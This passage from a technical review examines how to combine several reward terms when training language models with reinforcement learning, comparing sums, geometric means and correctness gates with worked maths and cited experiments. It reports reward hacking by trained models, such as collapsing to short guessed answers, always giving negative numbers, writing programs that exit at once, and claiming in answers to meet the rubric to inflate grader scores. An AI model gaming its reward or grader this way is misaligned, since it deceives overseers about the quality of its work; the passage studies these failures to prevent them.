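At equal weights, both rules should improve both terms, but the geometric mean improves correctness only about a fifth as fast as the sum. This is mainly because it penalises C, the most correct answer, as heavily as D, which is mostly wrong. At a weight of 0.75, correctness improves quickly under both rules and brevity gets worse. In this group, the weight matters more than the rule. The geometric mean can also make correctness worse, as in the earlier group of eight, where the only non-zero reward went to the least correct answer.

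Lu and Jiang's own method, Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation, measures these covariances during training and adjusts the weights to keep every covariance positive. In their experiments it gave more balanced results than the other methods, although the Lagrangian method was slightly more accurate at some points in training. Their method still uses a weighted sum, so these results suggest that changing the weights in response to what the model is learning can prevent some of the neglect that fixed weights allow. Comparing a geometric mean with this method would be more informative than another comparison with a fixed sum.

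## When one objective matters most: products and one-sided gates

A correct maths answer that is too long is still more useful than a brief wrong one. If correctness and brevity are yes-or-no terms, the geometric mean gives both answers zero reward whatever the weights, because one zero term makes the whole mean zero. A one-sided gate instead rewards a correct answer even if it is long, and adds a bonus for brevity only if the answer is correct.

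Li and colleagues compared a gate of this kind with sums and with the minimum of the terms. Their terms were all yes-or-no, so the minimum gives the same rewards as the geometric mean, and their results for the minimum also apply to the geometric mean.

### Why a sum drifts towards the easier term

Their analysis uses a simple model of training on a single prompt. The primary term is correctness and the secondary term is brevity, and each is either 0 or 1. The policy chooses among three actions:

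- Guessing is always brief, and is correct with probability η.
- Solving gives an answer that is both correct and brief with probability η. Otherwise the answer is long, and it is correct with probability ρ.
- The null action fails both terms.

If η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, guessing is correct 10% of the time and solving is correct 91% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). The table shows each outcome's reward and each action's average reward under three rules.

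| Rule | Neither | Brief only | Correct only | Both | Average for guessing | Average for solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.550 | 0.505 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.505 |

Under the sum, guessing earns more because it always satisfies one term, while solving sometimes satisfies neither. For any rule f that treats the terms alike, guessing leads by

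(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)).

This is positive if η and ρ are below 1 and the rule gives more reward for satisfying one term than for satisfying none. Li and colleagues prove that if, in addition, satisfying a further term never lowers the reward, GRPO's average updates drive the probability of guessing to 1 from any starting policy. In one calculation, the policy starts with a 45% chance of solving and a 5% chance of guessing. The chance of solving rises at first, but the chance of guessing then overtakes it and reaches 99% after about 10,000 updates.

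Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer wants. Suppose the designer's true preference is a weighted sum, with weight w_P on correctness and a smaller weight w_A on brevity. Then the drift is harmful only if ρw_P is greater than w_A. With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it is harmful for any ρ above about 0.11. With true weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, guessing is the better action.

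The theorem describes average updates in the long run, and convergence can be slow. One calculation with η = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5 took a million updates. The theorem's model also fixes η, so its policy can't learn to write shorter correct answers the way a real language model can. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem about whether a sum must fail.

The theorem doesn't cover unequal weights, but GRPO limits how much they help. If updates followed the average reward exactly, solving would win whenever brevity's weight was less than ρ times correctness's. But GRPO's standardisation cancels brevity's weight in groups with no correct answer, and such groups are common when ρ is small. For ρ = 0.3 and η = 0, starting from a policy that guesses 60% of the time, guessing won even when brevity's weight was a thousandth of correctness's.

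### Why multiplying leaves a tie

The theorem doesn't apply to the geometric mean because the mean is zero when only one term is satisfied. This makes f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) zero in the formula for guessing's lead. Guessing and solving both earn 1 with probability η and 0 otherwise, so their reward distributions are identical. The reward therefore doesn't favor solving, even though solving is correct nine times as often in the example.

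A tie in reward doesn't keep the two actions equally common. GRPO's average update to an action's score in the policy is proportional to

(probability of the action) × (average advantage of the action).

Guessing and solving have the same average advantage, so whichever the policy already chooses more often gains more. If η is above zero, a policy that starts with 45% solving and 5% guessing ends up always solving, and one that starts with the reverse ends up always guessing. If η is zero, every reward is zero and the policy never changes.

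Adding a floor to both terms breaks the tie in favour of guessing. With equal weights and a floor of 0.01, the reward is 0.01 for satisfying neither term, 0.1 for satisfying one and 1 for satisfying both. Satisfying one term now earns more than satisfying neither, so the theorem applies again. The average reward is 0.190 for guessing and 0.182 for solving.

Taking logarithms makes the reward equivalent to a sum. If both transformed terms have the same two possible values, their sum depends only on how many terms an answer satisfies. Li and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid transform on their own yes-or-no terms, and the results matched those of an ordinary sum to within random variation. This doesn't contradict the original experiments with that transform, which used graded scores.

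### Paying for correctness alone

Li and colleagues call their method Trust-Anchored Gating. With a primary term R_P and one secondary term R_A, the reward is

R = R_P × (1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ),

where λ sets the size of the bonus. A wrong answer gets 0 whether or not it is brief. A correct long answer gets 1/(1 + λ), and a correct brief one gets 1. Solving now leads guessing by (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ) on average, or 0.405 in the example with λ = 1.

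They prove that with this reward, GRPO's average updates lead to solving from any starting policy and for any positive λ, if η < 1 and ρ > 0. A brief wrong answer always gets the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. In the calculation where guessing came to dominate with the summed reward, solving reached 99% after 395 updates with the gated reward.

For yes-or-no terms, a designer can build the same gate from a geometric mean by setting a minimum score for brevity but not for correctness. A wrong answer still gets zero. A correct long answer gets the minimum score raised to the power of brevity's weight, so with equal weights a minimum of 0.25 gives a reward of 0.5, the same as with λ = 1.

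The value of λ affects training only in groups that contain a wrong answer, a correct long answer and a correct brief answer, because standardisation cancels the size of the gap when a group's rewards take only two values. Suppose a group of eight has two wrong answers, two correct long ones and four correct brief ones. With λ = 0.25, the correct long answers get an advantage of +0.24. With λ = 1, their reward falls below the group's mean and their advantage is −0.30, so a large bonus can make some correct answers less likely.

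The gate also produces a learning signal more often than a product does. In the earlier example of five yes-or-no terms, 94% of groups contain at least one answer that satisfies the primary term, but only 1.9% contain one that satisfies all five.

### Experiments with a brevity reward

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on hard maths problems for 500 steps, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer. The brevity term was 1 for answers under 200 tokens. They set λ to 1 and tested the models on 1,498 new problems. The table shows pass@4 (the share of problems a model solves at least once in four attempts), the average answer length in tokens, and the share of answers that are both correct and brief.

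| Training | 1.7B pass@4 | 1.7B length | 1.7B both | 4B pass@4 | 4B length | 4B both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 479 | 0.006 | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.043 | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.138 | 9 | 0.119 | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| Minimum | 0.142 | 9 | 0.125 | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 220 | 0.164 | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

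Training with the minimum produced the same behaviour as training with the sum. Both models wrote a nine-token template containing a guessed number. Training with the gate kept most of the accuracy of correctness-only training and shortened answers by 33% for the smaller model and 44% for the larger one.

The minimum did increase joint success compared with correctness-only training, from 0.043 to 0.125 for the smaller model and from 0.118 to 0.205 for the larger one. But the gate increased it further, to 0.164 and 0.332. The minimum rewards only joint success, so the models trained on it fell well short of the best available policy even by their own reward. A better-designed search might have avoided the collapse without changing the reward.

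The course of training probably explains this. Before training, about a quarter of the smaller model's few brief answers were correct, compared with about 6% of its long ones, perhaps because it answered briefly when a problem was easy. Under the minimum, a long correct solution gets no reward, so training did not encourage the model to learn to solve problems at length before learning to shorten its solutions. A bare guess was both correct and brief more often than a solution from the model trained only on correctness. The gate rewards long correct solutions, so a model can learn the two skills in that order.

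The simple model inaccurately assumes that guessing and solving produce joint successes equally often, which results in a tie. Here, guessing produced them more often at first.

The gate also made brief wrong answers more common. They made up 39% of the smaller model's answers after training with the gate, compared with about 7% after correctness-only training. Such answers earn nothing, but neither do long wrong ones, so once a model has learned to be brief, the reward does not encourage it to write more when it is going to fail. The smaller model's accuracy on single attempts stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, compared with 0.310 for correctness-only training.

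The collapse didn't occur with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained on easier problems, about half of which they could already solve on a single attempt, with a brevity limit of 128 tokens. With the minimum, both reached an accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62 because they learned to reason within the limit. The gate reached 0.657 and 0.627, and correctness-only training reached 0.766 for both. A product may therefore be adequate when joint successes are already common, though here it still reduced accuracy substantially.

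### Rewarding negative answers

In a second test, Li and colleagues imitated a faulty grader by setting the secondary term to 1 whenever the final answer was a negative number. Only about 5% of the problems had a negative correct answer, so the term conflicted with correctness on the rest.

| Training | 1.7B pass@4 | 1.7B negative answers | 4B pass@4 | 4B negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 3.6% | 0.634 | 3.9% |
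| Equal-weight sum | 0.026 | 99.9% | 0.041 | 100% |
| Sum, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.040 | 99.9% | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Minimum | 0.387 | 3.9% | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Gate | 0.494 | 3.3% | 0.632 | 4.1% |

Under the minimum, if the correct answer to a problem is 12, both 12 and −5 get zero. Only problems with negative answers can produce a reward, and a model that always answers with a negative number gets the sign right on those. The other 95% of problems give zero reward for any answer, so they don't discourage the habit. The smaller model learned slowly and kept its usual answers, while the larger one collapsed. The results don't show why the two sizes differed.

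A weight of 0.1 on the secondary term was safe for the larger model but not for the smaller one. In a separate sweep on the smaller model, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to collapse. The minimum also failed on both Llama models, with pass@4 of 0.083 and 0.235, compared with 0.935 and 0.936 for the gate.

Results from a larger Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, show why a short trial can mislead. With the equal-weight sum, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training for most of the run and then fell to 0.044. With the gate, accuracy finished at 0.711, compared with 0.708 for correctness-only training. The researchers don't report results for the minimum on this model.

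They also didn't test it on programming tasks, where the secondary term rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds. The sum reduced the larger Qwen model's pass@4 from 0.593 to 0.350, while the gate left it at 0.595 and produced slightly faster programs. When the limit was 3 milliseconds, too short for any correct program, models trained with the sum learned to write programs that exited immediately. Pass@4 fell to 0.108 for the larger model and to zero for the smaller one, while the gate kept it close to the level reached by training on correctness alone.

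All of the secondary terms were artificial, and every term was yes-or-no. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against multiplying one hard term and one easy term of this type, but they didn't test a geometric mean of graded scores. The geometric mean beat a sum in the drug-molecule experiments of Gao and colleagues, which used graded scores.

### Gates for graded scores

The formula for the gate also works with scores between 0 and 1, although Li and colleagues prove nothing about that case. Multiplying out gives

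r_P(1 + λr_A) = λ × r_P × (r_A + 1/λ).

The gate therefore ranks answers as an equal-weight geometric mean would after adding 1/λ to brevity alone. A large λ makes it nearly the same as the plain product, and as λ approaches zero only correctness matters. With λ = 1, the five answers used in earlier examples get these rewards:

| Answer | Correctness | Brevity | Equal-weight geometric mean | Gate |
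|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.592 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.300 | 0.495 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.300 | 0.120 |
| E | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.632 | 0.400 |

The gate ranks the decent answer A first and the long, nearly correct answer C second, ahead of both guesses. In the group of A, B, C and D, the GRPO advantages become +1.05, −0.58, +0.87 and −1.34. The update makes C more likely and the guess B less likely, whereas the equal-weight sum and geometric mean did the opposite.

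Under the gate, brevity can still make up for some lost correctness. Going from no brevity to full brevity multiplies the reward by 1 + λ, so at λ = 1 a fully brief answer earns the same reward as one with twice its correctness and no brevity. However, correctness is never lower than the reward. A reward of 0.5 therefore means correctness is at least 0.5, compared with at least 0.25 under the equal-weight geometric mean.

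Liu and colleagues describe a different gate, which counts the secondary term in full if the primary score reaches a threshold t and sets it to zero otherwise. If the designer then adds the two terms, a high score on one can still offset a lower score on the other above the threshold. With t = 0.7, an answer scoring 0.7 on correctness and 1.0 on brevity gets 1.7, while one scoring 1.0 and 0.5 gets only 1.5. The reward also jumps at the threshold, so the choice of t matters when the grader can't reliably distinguish scores on either side of it.

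### Making the length bonus depend on correctness

Liu and colleagues tested such a gate on the DeepSeek model from their length experiments. The model received the reward for staying within 4,000 tokens only if its answer was also correct. Adding this gated term to the correctness reward gives R_P(1 + R_A). Under GRPO this is equivalent to Li and colleagues' gate with λ = 1, because standardisation removes the constant factor. GDPO standardises the two terms separately, so its updates can differ.

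The table gives results on the AIME, where the model scored 55.4% before training and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its answers.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary length term | Accuracy, gated | Over the limit, ordinary | Over the limit, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2% | 53.3% | 2.1% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 57.7% | 0.2% | 12.3% |

Gating raised accuracy with both methods, but many more answers exceeded the limit, as one would expect if hard problems need longer solutions. With GRPO, accuracy was still lower than before training. On other benchmarks, the effect was small and depended on the method. GRPO's accuracy fell by about a percentage point on each of three benchmarks, including from 94.1% to 93.2% on MATH, while GDPO's rose by 1.9 points on AMC and 1.1 on Olympiad Bench.

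The gate also reduced the early drop in accuracy to a slight dip, after which accuracy recovered. Lowering the gated term's weight steadily increased the share of long answers, unlike lowering the ordinary term's weight. A gate can thus make weights more useful, because they are no longer needed to keep an easy term from dominating.

In a programming experiment, the primary term was the share of tests a program passed, and a program could earn the length bonus only if it passed all of them. A short program that passed nine of ten tests got 0.9, and passing the last one raised its reward to 2. With GDPO, the pass rate on Codeforces problems rose from 46.5% before training to 71.2%, and the share of answers over the length limit fell from 82.8% to 18.4%. Liu and colleagues didn't run this experiment with an ungated length term, so it doesn't show how much the gate contributed.

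They also added a third term that rewarded programs for running without errors, even if they failed every test. With GDPO, the Codeforces bug rate fell from 5.6% to 1.8%, but the pass rate fell slightly on all four benchmarks. With GRPO, the pass rate rose on three of the four. An ungated easy term evidently doesn't always displace the primary one, at least when running without errors is a step towards passing the tests.

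### Gating the quality of reasoning

A secondary term can also measure how an answer reached its conclusion. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, trained models on maths problems whose final part usually asks for a proof. A language model judges whether the proof is correct and rates the reasoning from 1 to 5. A wrong proof gets zero, and a correct one gets

0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, rating/4).

This is Li and colleagues' gate with λ = 2/3 and a graded secondary term. A correct proof with the lowest rating receives a reward of 0.7, so the quality of its reasoning can change the reward by at most 0.3.

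The researchers wanted to stop models from copying the claim and padding it with plausible but invalid steps. They compared the hard gate with a soft version, which allows some reward for a wrong proof, and with an ungated linear combination. Accuracy was 45.65% with the hard gate, 41.30% with the soft gate and 39.13% with the ungated combination. Without a gate, 34.2% of wrong proofs received a rating of at least 3.

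The argument for gates predicts this order, but the test set had only 46 problems. The three accuracies correspond to 21, 19 and 18 correct proofs, and results for the hard gate ranged from 20 to 22 across random seeds. These results are weak evidence that the hard gate is better than the soft one. The study also didn't compare the gate with a product of the two scores.

Each group contained only two answers, which makes GRPO sensitive to small differences in reward. If both proofs are correct and their style ratings are 3 and 4, their rewards are 0.9 and 1.0. Standardisation turns these into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as for a wrong proof and a correct one. The gate prevents good style from making up for a wrong proof, but it doesn't reduce the effect of small style differences between correct proofs.

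*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) is a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs. Verma describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and recommends gating a multi-objective reward on correctness when the model starts to exploit it. For a search agent with a five-term reward, he reports that a linear reward collapsed and describes a correctness gate based on the SiLU function, x/(1 + e^(−x)). SiLU rises smoothly from zero at x = 0, so such a gate can give partial credit without a sudden threshold.

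Verma also lists the finding that training collapsed when the F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, was the only reward term, but not when the reward had several terms. This complicates the case for dropping the secondary terms.

### Constraints and strict priorities

Instead of using a gate, a designer can maximise one term while requiring another to reach a target level on average. A Lagrangian method does this by adding the constrained term to the reward with a weight that rises while the term is below its target and falls while it is above.

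Li and colleagues tested one version with correctness as the main objective and brevity as the secondary term, which at least half of the answers had to satisfy. The weight on brevity started at 0.5 and fell to zero within about 20 steps once the answers exceeded that target. Training then continued on correctness alone, but the Qwen models still collapsed, with pass@4 of 0.140 and 0.222. By then they were probably writing too few worked solutions for training to reinforce. The same method kept the Llama models' accuracy above 0.6.

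This test constrained the term that was already easy. Requiring a minimum level of correctness and then maximising brevity would be closer to what a designer with one main objective wants, but the study didn't test that. Unlike a gate, such a constraint lets the designer state the required accuracy directly. However, it applies only to the average, so a model that must be right 60% of the time can write careful solutions to the easier problems and brief guesses for the rest. It earns a brevity reward for every guess, whereas under a gate those guesses would earn nothing.

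A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't solve the problem either. When Li and colleagues added a weak penalty to the sum, the models still collapsed to short guesses. With a penalty 100 times as strong, accuracy barely changed from its level before training.

Under a strict priority order, or lexicographic preference, brevity only breaks ties in correctness. For the graded answers above, this order ranks C above A because 0.9 is greater than 0.7, however much longer C is, whereas the gate with λ = 1 ranks A higher. A strict order suits cases where no gain in brevity justifies any loss of correctness, but exact ties are rare when scores are finely graded, so brevity has almost no influence. Rounding correctness to a few levels gives brevity more influence, though the designer must then choose the levels. Adding brevity to correctness with a tiny weight doesn't enforce a strict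 order under GRPO, because standardisation cancels that weight in any group without a correct answer.

Under the gated reward, a model with lower average accuracy can rank higher if it has more joint successes. At λ = 1, the average reward is half the accuracy plus half the joint success rate. For the smaller Qwen model, correctness-only training gives (0.310 + 0.043)/2 = 0.18 and training with the gate gives (0.282 + 0.164)/2 = 0.22. Under a strict order, the correctness-only model would rank higher because it is more accurate, even though the gated model gives nearly four times as many answers that are both correct and brief.

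### Naming the primary term

All of these gates require someone to decide which term comes first. That is easy for a maths problem with a known answer. It is harder for a medical chatbot that must be both accurate and safe, since an answer that fails either requirement may be worthless. A designer could multiply the essential terms together and gate only the optional ones, using

(accuracy × safety) × (1 + λ × brevity) / (1 + λ).

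This prevents brevity from compensating for a harmful answer, but it again multiplies accuracy by safety. If both are yes-or-no, an accurate but unsafe answer and a safe but inaccurate one both get zero, which creates the same difficulties as before. Li and colleagues leave cases with several primary terms to future work.

They propose a way to choose a single primary term automatically. Before the main training, they train a separate copy of the model on each term alone for 300 steps and measure each copy's reverse KL divergence per token from the original. This divergence is large when the copy often writes text that the original would almost never write. The term whose copy has the smallest divergence becomes the primary one.

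For the smaller Qwen model, the divergence was 3.47 after training on brevity and 0.29 after training on correctness. The method selected correctness in every maths and programming setting tested with the two Qwen models. Training on the secondary term moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as training on correctness did. The direction of the comparison matters, because measuring the divergence on text from the original model would have selected brevity for the larger model. That text rarely contains the shortcut learned in training, so the measure can miss it.

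The method works if a secondary term has a shortcut that the original model almost never uses, but it doesn't measure which objective matters more. In a simplified case where training on one term leads the policy to choose a single action every time, the divergence from the original model is −log p, where p is that action's original probability. If the original model solves problems 45% of the time and writes short guesses 5% of the time, the divergences are 0.80 for correctness and 3.00 for brevity, so correctness becomes the primary term because its divergence is smaller. If those probabilities are reversed, brevity becomes primary, so the method could protect the wrong objective when the original model already tends to write short guesses.

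Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence doesn't guarantee agreement with the designer's true goal. A designer who knows which term matters most should choose it directly. The designer also has to trust that term's grader, since any wrong answer that passes the correctness check also qualifies for the bonuses.

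## Wrong measurements and missing objectives

Li and colleagues' models learned to give short guesses even though the graders were accurate and the reward covered both correctness and brevity, so a better aggregation rule could help there. No aggregation rule can fix a reward that omits an objective or measures one wrongly, and some measurement errors do more damage when reward terms are multiplied than when they are added.

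### Objectives left out of the reward

An objective that falls to zero makes a geometric-mean reward zero only if the reward includes that objective. Suppose a system divides a budget of 3 units among three goods, and the true value is the equal-weight geometric mean of the three amounts. An even split has a true value of 1. If the designer rewards only the geometric mean of the first two amounts, the best allocation is (1.5, 1.5, 0), which earns a reward of 1.5 but has a true value of 0. Rewarding the sum of the first two would also leave nothing for the third.

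The table follows a system that starts with some of its budget unspent.

| Allocation | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1.25, 1.25, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| (1.45, 1.45, 0.1) | 1.45 | 0.59 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 0) | 1.50 | 0 |

At first the reward and the true value rise together. Once the system has spent the whole budget, it can raise the reward only by taking from the third good. Most of the damage comes at the very end, so a short trial would make this reward look safe.

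In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version. In their model, a person's utility depends on several attributes of the world, and it is continuous and rises with each one. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and raising any of them uses up limited resources. The reward depends on only some of the attributes, and it is also continuous and rises with each of those. The system eventually pushes the reward as close as possible to its maximum.

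Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a single state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest level. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. The proof requires only that the reward rises with each attribute it includes, so it applies to both a weighted sum and a geometric mean of positive terms.

The lowest level of an attribute may still be acceptable, but a second theorem gives conditions under which true utility falls without limit. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to produce these conditions. In the budget example, the loss is limited because the amounts of the goods can't fall below zero.

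The size of the loss also depends on how the true value combines the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a recommender system with four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being) whose squares can add up to at most 100. True utility is the sum of the four attributes. If no attribute can fall below zero, rewarding only two of them raises each of those to about 7.07, for a total of 14.1, compared with 20 when all four are at 5. The loss is 29%, whereas it was total in the budget example. Designers who multiply because they consider every objective essential can therefore lose the most by leaving one out.

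The weakest assumption for language models is that all attributes compete for the same resources. If an attribute left out of the reward tends to improve along with a rewarded one, training may improve it too.

In at least one experiment, though, qualities omitted from the reward got worse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, scoring each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. A grading model marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was a weighted average of the marks. In a medical run with a fairly accurate grader, three stronger models compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they were shown the rubric, but the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they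 were not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Multiplying the criteria might have protected the few that concerned errors, but it could not have protected conciseness on questions whose rubrics had no criterion for length. The evidence that the imbalance in weight caused the decline is correlational, since the researchers didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics.

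Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is for the system to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain in a suitably chosen reward is also a gain in true utility. This is hard to arrange when nobody has listed the omitted attributes. The second is to keep changing the reward. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained by raising it slightly, divided by the resources this uses. At each stage, the designer rewards only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the others fixed. This process converges to the best possible state.

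In the budget example at (1.25, 1.25, 0.5), the true value is most sensitive to the third good. Rewarding the first and third goods while holding the second fixed gives (0.875, 1.25, 0.875), which raises the true value from 0.92 to 0.985. Further rounds approach an even split. The designer must still be able to inspect all three goods occasionally, even if measuring the third for every output is impractical.

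### The theorem on unhackable rewards

A reward can also lead to worse outcomes without omitting anything. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the policies' expected returns under the two rewards. If J₁ is the measured reward and J₂ the true one, moving from π to π′ looks like progress but makes things worse. The pair is unhackable if no such policies exist.

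Their main theorem concerns the set of all policies, including those that act at random. On that set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Agreeing about every single answer isn't enough. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which score (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) on two terms. The geometric mean and the plain product put the answers in the same order, but they disagree about these policies:

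| Policy | Average geometric mean | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle answer | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The best answer 40% of the time, the worst 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

By this definition, even these two rules are hackable with respect to each other.

The theorem holds because the expected return is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. For a single prompt, these frequencies are the probabilities of the answers. Policies with the same expected reward lie on a plane, and the planes for different values are parallel. If two rewards have planes at different angles, some small change in the probabilities raises one expected reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies close to the best one doesn't prevent this, because small changes in every direction are still possible.

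A geometric mean computed for each output is an ordinary reward function, because it assigns a fixed number to each pair of prompt and output. The theorem therefore applies to it as it does to a sum.

The SER criterion, a geometric mean of average returns, is not linear in those frequencies, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A similar argument applies if the averages are positive and the terms can vary independently. For a small change in the policy, the criterion behaves like a weighted sum in which term k's weight is proportional to w_k divided by the term's current average. If the true objective weights the terms in different proportions at that point, some small change in the policy raises the criterion and lowers the true value.

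A geometric mean can rank policies wrongly when the true value is a weighted sum. Suppose outcome X scores (1, 0.1) on two objectives, outcome Z scores (0.1, 1), and the true value is a sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The scalarised expected returns (SER) criterion, which here takes the equally weighted geometric mean of the expected scores, gives 0.55 to a half-and-half mixture of X and Z and 0.316 to X alone. It therefore ranks the mixture above X, although the mixture's true value is 0.55 and X's is 0.64.

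If only a finite number of policies is possible, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any reward there is another that is unhackable with respect to it and is neither equivalent to it nor constant. In one of their examples, cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3. A reward of one point per room is hackable because it gives 2 points for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which has a true value of 2.5, but only 1 point for cleaning the kitchen alone, which has a true value of 3.

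A product of three yes-or-no terms would avoid this problem. It equals 1 when all three rooms are clean, which is also the best true outcome, and 0 otherwise, so it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. But it can rank a worse policy above a better one if the robot can act at random. For example, cleaning everything 10% of the time and nothing otherwise has an average product of 0.1 and a true value of 0.55, while always cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen has a product of 0 and a true value of 4.5.

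The paper acknowledges that its definition is strict. Two reward functions count as a hackable pair if they rank any two policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to encounter it. The theorem therefore shows only that switching to a geometric mean doesn't guarantee protection against reward hacking, not that all aggregation rules are equally dangerous.

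### How errors pass through a product

Suppose a grader's score for term k is the true score r_k times an error factor e_k, so that e_k = 1 means an accurate score. The measured geometric mean is then

log G_measured = log G_true + w₁ log e₁ + w₂ log e₂ + … + w_K log e_K.

The effect of a grading error on the reward depends on the error's relative size and the term's weight, and these effects combine across terms. With five equally weighted terms, a grader that gives 0.01 instead of 0.02 lowers the reward by 13%, as does one that gives 0.5 instead of 1.0. Under an equal-weight sum, the first error would lower the reward by 0.002 and the second by 0.1. A grader that is reliable only to within 0.01 is therefore adequate for good outputs but poor for bad ones, where an error of that size changes the geometric mean most.

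If the logarithms of the errors each have a standard deviation of s and an average correlation of ρ with one another, the error in log G at equal weights has a standard deviation of

s × √((1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K).

For five terms and s = 0.3, this is 0.13 if the errors are independent, 0.23 if ρ is 0.5 and 0.30 if the errors are identical. Adding terms averages out errors only to the extent that the graders' errors differ.

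This formula describes random errors, but training makes overrated outputs more common. A policy gains more from inflating one score when the other scores are high. If a trick raises one of five equally weighted scores from 0.1 to 1, it multiplies the combined reward by about 1.58, which is a larger increase when the reward was already high.

| True scores on the other four terms | Gain under the sum | Gain under the geometric mean |
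|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

Fooling one grader raises the reward less under a geometric mean than under a sum when the output is bad in every other respect. But when the fooled term is the only one holding the output back, the reward rises about twice as much as it would under the sum. That term is often the hardest to satisfy honestly, so the incentive to improve the weakest term is also an incentive to fool its grader.

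### Wrong zeros

If five graders each wrongly return zero for 5% of perfect outputs, independently of one another, at least one of them does so for 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% of perfect outputs. The geometric mean gives those outputs a reward of zero. A weighted arithmetic mean would give perfect outputs an average reward of 0.95, and almost never zero.

| Number of terms | Zeros if each grader errs 1% of the time | Zeros if each grader errs 5% of the time |
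|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 64.2% |

Under GRPO, these mistakes are harmful once the model is good. With five graders that each err 5% of the time, 87% of groups of eight perfect outputs contain at least one zero. If exactly one output gets a zero, its advantage is −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. Random zeros mostly add noise, because they affect all perfect outputs equally often. But if a grader tends to miss correct content in an unusual style, training discourages that style.

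Error rates in practice can be higher than 5%. The more accurate of Mahmoud and colleagues' two training graders, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly marked a criterion as unmet in 3.2% of all its medical judgements. Most criteria were in fact unmet. If about 30% were met, as the untrained model's figures roughly imply, the grader missed about 11% of those. The rubrics the researchers analysed had 26 criteria on average. If misses were independent, a strict product over that many criteria would give zero to about 95% of perfect answers. The rate might be lower for answers that state everything clearly, but a veto on every criterion in a long rubric is impractical with such a grader.

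A floor limits the damage from each wrong zero. Grading each term three times and taking the majority would cut a 5% error rate to 0.7%, and the share of perfect outputs that get at least one zero from 22.6% to 3.6%. This works only if the three grades err independently, but a grader that misreads an answer once may well misread it again.

### When one trick raises every term

When graders tend to make the same errors, the product is wrongly zero less often, but a bad output is more likely to pass every grader. Suppose each of five graders wrongly passes a worthless output 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the output passes all five about 3 times in 10 million. If they always err together, it gets full marks 5% of the time, so the product is no safer than a single grader.

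Rubric-based training is close to the second case because one model usually grades every criterion, often in a single reading. *OPD Before RL* appears to be a typical example of this risk.

In this 2026 paper, researchers searched a model's training answers for phrases claiming that the answer was correct or met the rubric. These answers scored 0.83 on average, but only 0.42 when a grader told not to reward such claims marked them again. Part of that drop may reflect stricter grading in general. If such a claim doubles the score on every criterion, it also doubles the geometric mean.

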